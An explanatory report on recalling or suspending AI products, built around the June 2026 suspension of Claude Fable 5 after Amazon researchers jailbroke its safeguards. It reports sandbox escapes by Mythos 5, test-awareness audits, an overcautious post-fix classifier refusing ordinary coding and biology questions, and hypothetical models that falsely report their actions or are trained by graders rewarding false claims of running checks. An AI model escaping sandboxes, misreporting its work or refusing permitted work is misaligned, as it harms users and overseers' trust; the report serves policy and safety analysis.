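# Recalling or suspending AI products after a risk is found, and warning the companies that share it

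## How AI products are supplied and what can be taken back

Recalling an AI product means taking it back from people who already have it, or stopping it from working for them. A recall may be needed before anyone has been harmed. For example, a company training or testing a new AI model may find a danger in it and then realise that products already in use, its own or other companies', may have the same danger. The company's options then depend on how those products reached their users, because that determines who can switch a model off and who knows it is in use.

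An AI model is a trained program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A product consists of a model and everything around it, including the app or website, standing instructions to the model, filters, and links to other software. European Union law calls the product an "AI system".

### Developers, downstream providers and deployers

A developer is a company that trains an AI model. A downstream provider builds and supplies a product using another company's model, and a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI product in its own work. For example, a software firm might build an appointment assistant on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and sell it to a medical clinic. OpenAI or Anthropic is then the developer, the software firm is the downstream provider, and the clinic is the deployer.

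EU law divides the roles differently. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, a "provider" is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) and puts it on the market under their own name. Both the developer and the software firm fit this definition, and in its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) treats the developer as provider of the model and the firm as provider of the system. The Act uses "downstream provider" in a wider sense than the one above, because it includes a developer that builds its own model into a product. "Deployer" has nearly its everyday meaning but excludes people who use AI for private purposes.

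A firm that adapts somebody else's model does not usually become the provider of that model. The European Commission's rough test is whether the adaptation used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* says most adaptations fall well short of that. It adds that the Commission's guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

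One company can hold several roles at once. OpenAI, for example, does research, supplies models to other businesses and runs its own chatbot (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, 2026).

### Four routes from developer to user

Suppose a developer trains one language model and supplies it in every way it can, and a receptionist at the clinic ends up using it.

The most direct way to supply an AI model is through the developer's own app. A clinic receptionist types a question into a website or phone app, and the model runs on computers the developer controls. The developer can switch the model off for everyone, or replace it with another, without needing access to the receptionist's device. It also knows which accounts are active. But if the receptionist signed up with a private email address, the clinic's managers may not know that the model is being used in their work.

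The second route is an application programming interface, or API, a channel through which one company's software sends requests to another's. The software firm's appointment assistant sends the receptionist's question to the developer's model and shows the reply under the firm's own brand. Either company can now stop the product. The developer can cut off access to the model for all its API customers or for this firm alone, and the firm can take its assistant offline or switch it to another model. The developer knows that the firm is a customer and can count its requests, but it may not know that they come from a clinic. The clinic may not know which model the assistant uses.

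Even a careful buyer may be unable to find out what an AI product contains. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) points out that outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether a "model" is a single trained program or a bundle of parts, some of them programmed by hand. The developer, the app maker and the user can also each give the model instructions, and *Prompt Governance?* (2026) notes that they do not fully see one another's rules. A fault found in the developer's tests may therefore never appear in a clinic's assistant built on the model, and the assistant may have faults the developer has never seen.

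Many businesses buy models through a cloud reseller, a company that rents out computing power and also sells other companies' models. On this third route, the company that runs the model is the one that can switch it off, and which company that is varies by service. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, AWS copies the developer's model software into accounts that AWS owns, and the developer has no access to those accounts, to the logs, or to what customers type and receive. A developer that wants its model taken off Bedrock has to ask AWS to remove it. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic asked AWS to cut off all users of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports.

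Microsoft's cloud has a different arrangement for Anthropic's models. The clinic could buy Claude through Microsoft and pay for it on its Microsoft bill, but Microsoft names Anthropic as the company that operates the model, even when it runs on Microsoft's machines. Microsoft itself operates OpenAI's models on the same cloud, and InfoQ (2026) says this difference frustrates European customers. AWS offers both arrangements. When it announced Fable 5, AWS (2026) offered the model on Bedrock and on Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates. Two AWS customers using the same model can therefore depend on different companies to switch it off.

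Access to a model's prompts and outputs can also change while the model is on sale. When Fable 5 came out, Bedrock customers could use it only if they let AWS send their prompts and the model's outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and have staff review them. Anthropic wanted the material to catch new kinds of attack. AWS has since changed this and, according to its *Data retention* page, now keeps the material itself for up to 30 days and may review it, while Anthropic does not receive it. Anthropic knows the model best but therefore does not read what it does on Bedrock. A developer can still attach conditions to sales through a reseller. Anthropic classes the later Fable 5.1 as a Covered Model, and such models come with extra rules on data retention, safety review and access wherever customers buy them (AWS, 2026).

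The fourth route is a download. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. Anyone can copy the files of such an open-weight model. The appointment assistant might then run on the software firm's own server or on a machine in the clinic's back office. Whoever runs a copy can switch off only that copy, and the developer cannot switch off copies that others run. A website that hosts the files, such as Hugging Face, can stop offering them, but this does not affect copies that people already have. Partnership on AI, a group of companies, researchers and civil society organisations, acknowledges in its voluntary *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* that such websites cannot easily monitor what people do on their own machines. *Deployment Corrections*, a plan for responding to dangerous models after release,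 leaves out open models because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable", and advises developers of the most advanced models to keep control over access.

A company can supply the same model in several of these ways at once. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) mentions the Chinese company Alibaba, which publishes the weights of models and also charges businesses to run them on its cloud. If Alibaba switched off its hosted version of a model, the downloaded copies would still work.

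### Recall, withdrawal, suspension and rollback

The EU AI Act defines a recall as any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it, when deployers already have it. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. A withdrawal therefore stops further supply but doesn't affect what customers already have, though in ordinary speech people say "withdraw" for both. Both definitions cover AI systems and don't mention models on their own, so they fit the clinic's appointment assistant more easily than the model it runs on.

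Withdrawing a physical product from sale and recalling it from customers are separate jobs. A shop can clear a faulty toaster from its shelves in an afternoon, but getting the toasters back from people's kitchens takes months. For a model that runs on a company's servers, withdrawal and recall are mostly the same, because the company supplies the product each time the model answers, and the product stops working when the company stops supplying it. For a model released as downloadable files, they are completely separate. Taking the files off a website withdraws the model, but a recall would require everyone who has a copy to delete it.

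A suspension is a withdrawal that a company means to end once it has fixed a stated problem. The web edition of *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, places suspension between restricting a model to fewer uses and retiring it for good. A rollback replaces a model version with an earlier one. It keeps the product running, but it helps only if the earlier version is free of the danger. A company may also have a fallback model, which takes over requests when the company blocks or withdraws the usual one.

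Ordinary retirement gives customers much more notice. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page lists June 9, 2027, a year after launch, as the earliest date the model might be retired, with a legacy period of at least six months. Customers who relied on such a schedule would have been unprepared in June 2026, when Anthropic asked AWS to cut off access to the model three days after it went on sale.

### How a danger found in testing can exist in products already in use

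A development-stage risk is a danger found while a developer is training or testing a model, before or apart from its release. Many developers publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a limit. Each company writes its own framework, although developers that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice submit theirs to the European Commission.

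A developer may find a weakness in a safeguard, a measure that stops a model from causing harm or being used to cause it. AWS explained at the launch of Fable 5 that the model's safeguards pass harmful requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and health to an older fallback model, Opus 4.8, which answers instead. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In June 2026, according to press reports that Fortune (2026) summarised, researchers at Amazon used a series of prompts to draw restricted information about cyberattacks out of Anthropic's model. In November 2025, the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about half when they had ten attempts, so finding a jailbreak does not by itself set a product apart from its rivals.

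A danger in one model matters to users of another product when the two have something in common. Cen and colleagues write that organisations can inherit risk from one another along the supply chain. This can happen in four main ways. The faults described below are invented, and the real products named alongside them are included only to show what companies share.

The closest link is a shared base model, a general model from which companies make more specialised ones. Suppose a developer tests a new legal assistant and finds that it makes up court rulings whenever a question mentions a certain year. The fault is in the base model, which the developer also used to make a tax assistant that has been on sale since last spring. Such families are common. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with and without certain safeguards, and Partnership on AI lists the chatbot Vicuna and the medical model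 Meditron as adaptations of Llama, a model that Meta published.

Models can also share training data. Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, and LAION, a collection of images, are open to any developer. Suppose somebody has planted pages in a public collection so that a model trained on them will reveal passwords when given a certain phrase. One developer notices this during training. Two competitors used the same collection a year earlier, and only testing would show whether their models learned the same behavior.

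Products built on different models may rely on the same safeguard. Meta, for example, offers Llama Guard as a content filter that others can build into their apps. Suppose a bank's chatbot and a school's homework helper run on models from different developers but share a filter that misses Welsh-language requests for poison recipes. Both products need a better filter, even though neither model developer has changed anything or made a mistake.

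The fourth link is a shared supplier or method. Scale AI, for example, sells data services and helps companies adapt models. Suppose a developer trains a new coding model with a grader bought from a contractor. The grader gives full marks for claiming to have run checks, even if none were run, so the model's output includes false claims of this kind. Three other developers bought the same grader. A fifth wrote its own after reading the same research paper, and that grader has the same flaw.

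In all four cases, the common element is a reason to test the other product, but it does not prove that the product has the same danger. Later training may have removed the danger, or another safeguard may catch it. Some links are also easier for a developer to trace than others. A developer knows which of its own products come from which base model, but it seldom knows who else hired its contractor. Public information fills only part of this gap. Cen and colleagues used more than 13,000 documents to map relationships between about 9,700 organisations in the AI industry, and they caution that public documents leave out private deals and that their coverage is most extensive around the large model companies.

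A developer may therefore understand a danger well but have only a rough idea of where else it exists. The law, company promises and outside proposals differ on when a company should act on such a finding, whom it should tell, and how it can contain the risk in products it may not control.

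## The worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic switched off its newest AI model, Claude Fable 5, for all users worldwide, three days after releasing it. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of the model's safeguards, and the US government had responded by ordering Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the order was the first known use of US export controls, the rules on what companies may send abroad, against a particular AI model. The model came back on July 1 with an extra safeguard.

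Another company's researchers found the weakness in a product already on sale, and a government decided how to respond. Anthropic considered the finding minor and wanted to keep the model available. The case therefore differs from one in which a developer finds a risk in its own tests and acts on it.

### The release and Amazon's report

Anthropic had previously restricted access to this class of models because they are unusually good at hacking. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to 12 companies, and later to about 40 more, through Project Glasswing, so they could fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers found them. On June 9 it released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5 went on general sale. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards would pass requests to the older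 Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that some of those requests would be harmless.

The US government knew Fable 5 was coming. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had tested the safeguards with the company for thousands of hours in total. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an unnamed source close to Anthropic as saying that the company had told the government about the planned release several times and that nobody objected.

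Relations between Anthropic and the government were nonetheless poor. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Officials were also unhappy about Glasswing. They had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's report may therefore have triggered the order without being the only reason for it.

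Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company, and sells its models through AWS. Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 in the days after the launch, found a jailbreak and promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan. The government learned of it on June 11, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. They suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other developers. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reported.

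It is unclear whether Amazon volunteered the information. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Asked about the order at a House hearing in July, he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised the matter. He said, "It wasn't based on a phone call," and attributed the decision to the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

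### How an order about foreign nationals became a shutdown for everyone

Anthropic and the government give different accounts of June 12. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. Eastern giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no details. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* places the 90 minutes after the written order. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic had a brief chance to withdraw the model itself before the order came, though the reasons it was given were vague.

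The written order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence from the Commerce Department before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, "until further notice", but did not forbid anyone to use the models. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

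US export rules also apply inside the country. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, the law can treat this as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The order therefore covered a French exchange student in Boston and many of Anthropic's staff, as well as a programmer in Toronto.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and some users reached the model through resellers and other companies' apps. The order took effect immediately, and any answer to an unidentified user could have violated it. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, including US citizens, whom the order did not mention.

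### What customers and resellers heard, and what stopped working

Anthropic posted a notice on its status page at 8:50 p.m., three and a half hours after receiving the order, according to *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) by IsDown, a service that collects such notices from many companies. At 9:26 p.m. AWS told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, and that they could keep using other models "in full confidence". IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserves the AWS notice.

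The news then reached companies further down the supply chain. APIYI, a smaller reseller that gets Claude through AWS, announced at 10:25 p.m. that it was pausing Fable 5 too, and promised in *claude-fable-5 supply paused* (2026) to resume when its source did. GitHub (2026), which had offered Fable 5 in its programming assistant Copilot, added a note to its own launch announcement that apologised for the disruption and listed the Claude models that still worked. None of these companies could give a date for the model's return.

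Customers had little time to prepare. Simon Willison, a software developer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. He recorded in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the replies stopped at 9:59 p.m., 69 minutes after Anthropic's status notice and 33 minutes after AWS's. He received an error message telling him to use Opus 4.8.

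After the shutdown, requests for Fable 5 failed. The API did not make that switch for him, although it does when Fable 5's safeguards block a request. An app that specified the model by name would have stopped working until somebody changed its settings, unless its maker had already arranged a fallback. Greenberg Traurig warned that the order mattered especially to companies whose software automatically adopts the latest model. Such a company might have moved to Fable 5 during the model's three days on sale without anyone there deciding to.

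Anthropic's status log, as copied by IsDown (2026), shows that errors on Opus 4.8 rose that night at 10:03 p.m., four minutes after Willison lost access to Fable 5. Customers switching to Opus 4.8 all at once could have caused the rise, but the log includes no cause and lists more errors on the model on June 15 and 16.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on June 23. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, and it told the court that losing the models had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). That is a strong claim about a model that had been on sale for three days and whose predecessor was still available. Legion argued that AI moves so fast that a company cannot catch up if it falls behind during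 a suspension.

The shutdown also interrupted safety work by the UK's AI Security Institute, which lost access to the models while evaluating them. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some lawmakers in Europe described Washington's power to cut off a model as a "kill switch" and called for the European Union to secure AI of its own.

### The dispute over Amazon's finding

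Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, a task that its safeguards were supposed to block. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much this mattered.

Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had not given anyone access to the hacking abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

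Anthropic explains that Fable 5's safeguards blocked the task because it sets them to refuse many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. By its account, Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards only for requests within this margin. The company contrasts this with a universal jailbreak, which would open up a whole class of harmful behavior. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by June 30.

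Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong commercial reason to play the problem down, so outside opinions matter. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the contents, and that the researchers had asked the kind of questions people need to ask when defending their own software. About 100 security professionals, including some from Google and Nvidia, signed an open letter urging the government to drop the controls. They agreed that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but wrote that "they are not uniquely good at these tasks" (Kahn, 2026). Moussouris also signed the letter, so it is not fully independent of her review.

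The government published no technical case of its own, and most of what is known about its reasons comes from unnamed officials. One told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the order would never have come if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Nolan also mentions a press report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The evidence for this is unclear, and Anthropic said the White House never raised it with them.

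The two sides seem to have been judging different things. Anthropic looked at what this jailbreak let an attacker do that was otherwise impossible, and found very little. The officials' remarks are mostly about the underlying model, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other. Even a minor jailbreak would concern someone worried about attackers gaining those abilities, because a worse one may follow. Anthropic had written that people would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. But it also argued that no developer can prevent jailbreaks completely, and that withdrawing models over narrow ones would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

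If, as Anthropic's comparison with weaker models suggested, several developers' models could do what Amazon's researchers reported, then any danger was present in those products too. In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, asked Lutnick whether the worrying capability was unique to one developer and whether his department had tested all models against the same standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had been given the facts and a chance to fix the problem.

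Kessler's evidence in July leaves the matter unresolved. Asked who had assessed the risk, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested both the June version of Fable 5's safeguards and the improved version, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that prompted the order, and the case for the order would have to rest on the model's power.

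### Whether access to a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for something, without first making a public rule for everyone. Lutnick's letter cited a law that allows interim controls on new technology essential to national security, and a regulation about products that might end up with foreign military intelligence services.

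Lawyers found two large gaps in this reasoning. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, apart from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, or treated access over the internet as an export. BIS had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on a company's servers is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought BIS lacked it.

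A person who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's possible reply that access might still amount to handing over the technology bit by bit, since someone could send the model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers, a method called distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing because the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though someone could, with effort, work out the source code from it.

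The regulation on military intelligence was also an awkward fit, because it concerns a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, while the order covered foreign nationals from all countries. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground".

Legion's lawsuit asked a court to decide whether the department had exceeded its powers, but the government lifted the controls a week after Legion filed it. BIS has shown no sign of giving up the tool. Kessler told the House committee that no other department had conducted a review and that an "is informed" letter does not require one. He added that BIS could restrict the spread of a model whose developer had not shared it with the government first, and that the industry now knew this, S&P Global reported. Such sharing is voluntary under an executive order President Trump signed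 on June 2, ten days before the shutdown.

### The return of the two models

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Officials were reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. In later talks, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick in person. US officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it dealt with their security concerns, according to Fortune (2026).

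Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it has fewer safeguards. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Access is easier to control when a model goes to a limited group of named organisations than when it goes to the general public. Lutnick attached a list of approved organisations and exempted their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own, from the licence requirement, so those users' nationality did not have to be checked. He kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

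For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of misuse. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. When it does, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The figure covers only that technique, so it gives little indication of how well the classifier would handle a different one. The classifier also falls well short of the unbreakable safeguards that officials had reportedly wanted.

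The new classifier blocks more harmless requests than before, especially in everyday programming and debugging. Anthropic admitted this but gave no figure for the increase. Moussouris had predicted in June that any attempt at a fix would only make the model less useful to defenders. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, users complained within days of the return that Fable 5 had become more restrictive with code and was refusing basic questions about biology. Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate work.

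Anthropic could have added a classifier like this while Fable 5 stayed on sale. A developer acting on its own finding would have had that choice, and could have weighed the risk of leaving the model available for a few more weeks against the disruption to its customers. The shutdown did stop anyone from using the technique on Fable 5 while Anthropic worked on the fix. How much that helped depends on whether the technique was dangerous, and other models that could do the same things remained available throughout.

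Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30. The next day Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own website, apps and API, and promised to bring it back on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's cloud as quickly as possible. Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Claude, got an answer from Fable 5 on AWS's Bedrock service on July 1, but two other ways of reaching the model there returned errors, and the company could not identify the cause (*Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations at first, while Anthropic negotiated access for its other Glasswing partners.

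When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5's return, it promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign staff to help with the tests. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to let them test the safeguards it builds in response. It said it would provide computing power for government research, monitor jailbreak reporting channels around the clock, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity.

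No statute requires the company to keep these promises, but some of them became conditions of the model's return. In his letter of June 30, Lutnick cited as his reasons Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity involving the two models, and work with the government on how it releases these and future models. He reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if the company breaks these commitments or if circumstances change, as Baran (2026) reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

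## From a finding in testing to a decision about products in use

When a developer finds a danger in its own tests, it usually has no government order or customer complaint to respond to. It has to work out for itself whether the danger extends to products already on sale, and what to do if it does. To do this, it reproduces the finding, tests released models for it, rates its severity, chooses a response and sets a date to review that choice.

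In a hypothetical case, a developer is testing a new model for office work. In a few runs, the model finds a full calendar, cancels someone's appointment to make room for a new one, and reports that it changed nothing else. Clinics are using an appointment assistant built on an older model from the same developer. Patients may already be losing appointments without anyone knowing why.

### Reproducing the finding and testing older models

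An odd result can come from a mistake in the test. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected some health-related scores it had published for its model GPT-6 Astra because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation (OpenAI, 2026). In the calendar case, the developer would repeat the test with new calendars and differently worded requests, and check that the test software was not deleting the appointments itself.

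The developer would then run the same test on the older model. A short test without failures is weak evidence that this model is safe. If a model wrongly cancels an appointment in 3% of runs, there is a 54% chance that 20 runs will show no failures, compared with a 5% chance for 100 runs. The developer also needs to test the assistant that clinics use, since the software firm may have added a confirmation step or given the model more control over the calendar.

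Developers often check whether a new model still has weaknesses found in older ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company tested it with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. To check an older model for a newly found weakness, a developer has to run new tests on products it may think it has finished testing.

When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it compared the model with others in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files and systems a model can reach. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and recorded how often each model used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios and Opus 5.5, another recent model, in 3.3%. Mythos 5, which Anthropic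 had released to selected organisations in June, did so in 39%.

Headlines such as *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) focused on the new model's improvement. The same comparison also shows that the old model, which organisations had been using for months, escaped sandboxes more often.

It is unclear what, if anything, Anthropic did about Mythos 5 after this result. Before the November tests, the company had been working to give more security teams access to the model, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. In the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it had also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior (behavior that goes against what a developer intends) from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

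Customers may have built better sandboxes than the ones tested, so the 39% figure should not be read as the share of customers' sandboxes that Mythos 5 gets out of. But anyone relying on a sandbox to contain Mythos 5 would want to know about the finding, and could respond without giving up AI altogether. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic advertises the new versions as faster and cheaper than 5.1.

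The low figure for Mythos 5.2 is less certain than it looks because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. In a separate set of audits, Anthropic examined models' internal activity for signs that they were treating the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. It found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), a LessWrong user, objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how test awareness changes the model's behavior, or even in which direction. Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 had nearly the same sandbox score despite the gap between 43% and 36%, so test awareness does not obviously explain the low rate, but two models are too few to rule it out.

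### Rating severity

Once a developer knows which products share a fault, it has to decide how serious the fault is. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which rates jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

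An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Nothing new | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or types of attack |
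| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted researcher | A technique that is already public |

The sum of the four scores gives an initial level, unless the jailbreak scores zero for capability gain. In that case, scoring stops at CJS-0, however easy the jailbreak is to find and use.

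Assessors can raise the initial level if they judge that it understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. They might raise it because the model has revealed a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, because no quick fix exists, or because attackers could combine the jailbreak with others. The rule makes it harder for a developer to downplay a problem in its own product, though the developer can still give low initial scores on the four axes.

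Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability, made public in December 2021, in popular logging software. If someone had used a jailbreak that month to make a model find Log4Shell, and no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak that makes a model do essentially the same thing today rates CJS-0, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

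*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, calls the four axes a solid foundation but objects that they leave out where the model is in use. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is a much smaller problem than the same jailbreak of a model that can change a company's live systems by itself. The article compares the draft with CVSS, a severity score for software flaws. US federal agencies used CVSS for years to decide which flaws to repair first, until the government's cybersecurity agency replaced it with a method that gives more weight to circumstances. A developer deciding about products in use would likewise need more than one rating per jailbreak. In response to the same jailbreak, it might cut off customers whose models control live systems but leave customer-service chatbots running.

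Resilient Cyber also argues that a scale will lack credibility if the companies whose models it rates own and maintain it. It would prefer an owner such as OWASP, a software security organisation with its own draft scoring system. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, so the recommendation is not neutral. OWASP's system has the advantage of covering faults other than jailbreaks, including agents that act against their users' intentions. Anthropic's scale does not cover the false report about the clinic's calendar.

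### When rival products have the same weakness

Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools makes sense if attackers can get the same help anywhere, because blocking that help would inconvenience honest users and barely affect attackers. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to its safeguards. It wants to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, but it regards help with finding the rest as useful to defenders. In Fable 5.1, released in September, it allowed all users to search source code for vulnerabilities.

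Log4Shell is a favorable example for this rule, however, because both attackers and defenders have caught up. Scanners detect the flaw, and owners of affected software have had years to repair it. Suppose instead that three developers sell models that, when jailbroken, give criminals the same help with a new kind of attack that nobody can defend against yet. Each developer compares its model with the other two, finds no capability gain and rates its own jailbreak CJS-0. All three have followed the rule correctly, so none of them acts, even though fixing all three models would stop the attack.

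A developer's own older models can also be part of the baseline. When Anthropic played down the Fable 5 jailbreak in June, the weaker models in its comparison included its own Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5. That was reasonable evidence of what attackers could already do. But a company that still sells a poorly protected old model could use the same argument to avoid restricting a new one, when it might do better to restrict both.

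One remedy would be to score each jailbreak twice, once against the tools available now and once against those that would remain if every developer with the same weakness fixed it. A large difference would show that the developers need to act together. Anthropic's draft scores jailbreaks only against the tools available at the time.

The baseline is also irrelevant to faults like the one in the calendar. Criminals can switch from one model to another, but a clinic's patients depend on the assistant the clinic has chosen. Fixing that assistant solves their problem completely, even if a rival's assistant also cancels appointments.

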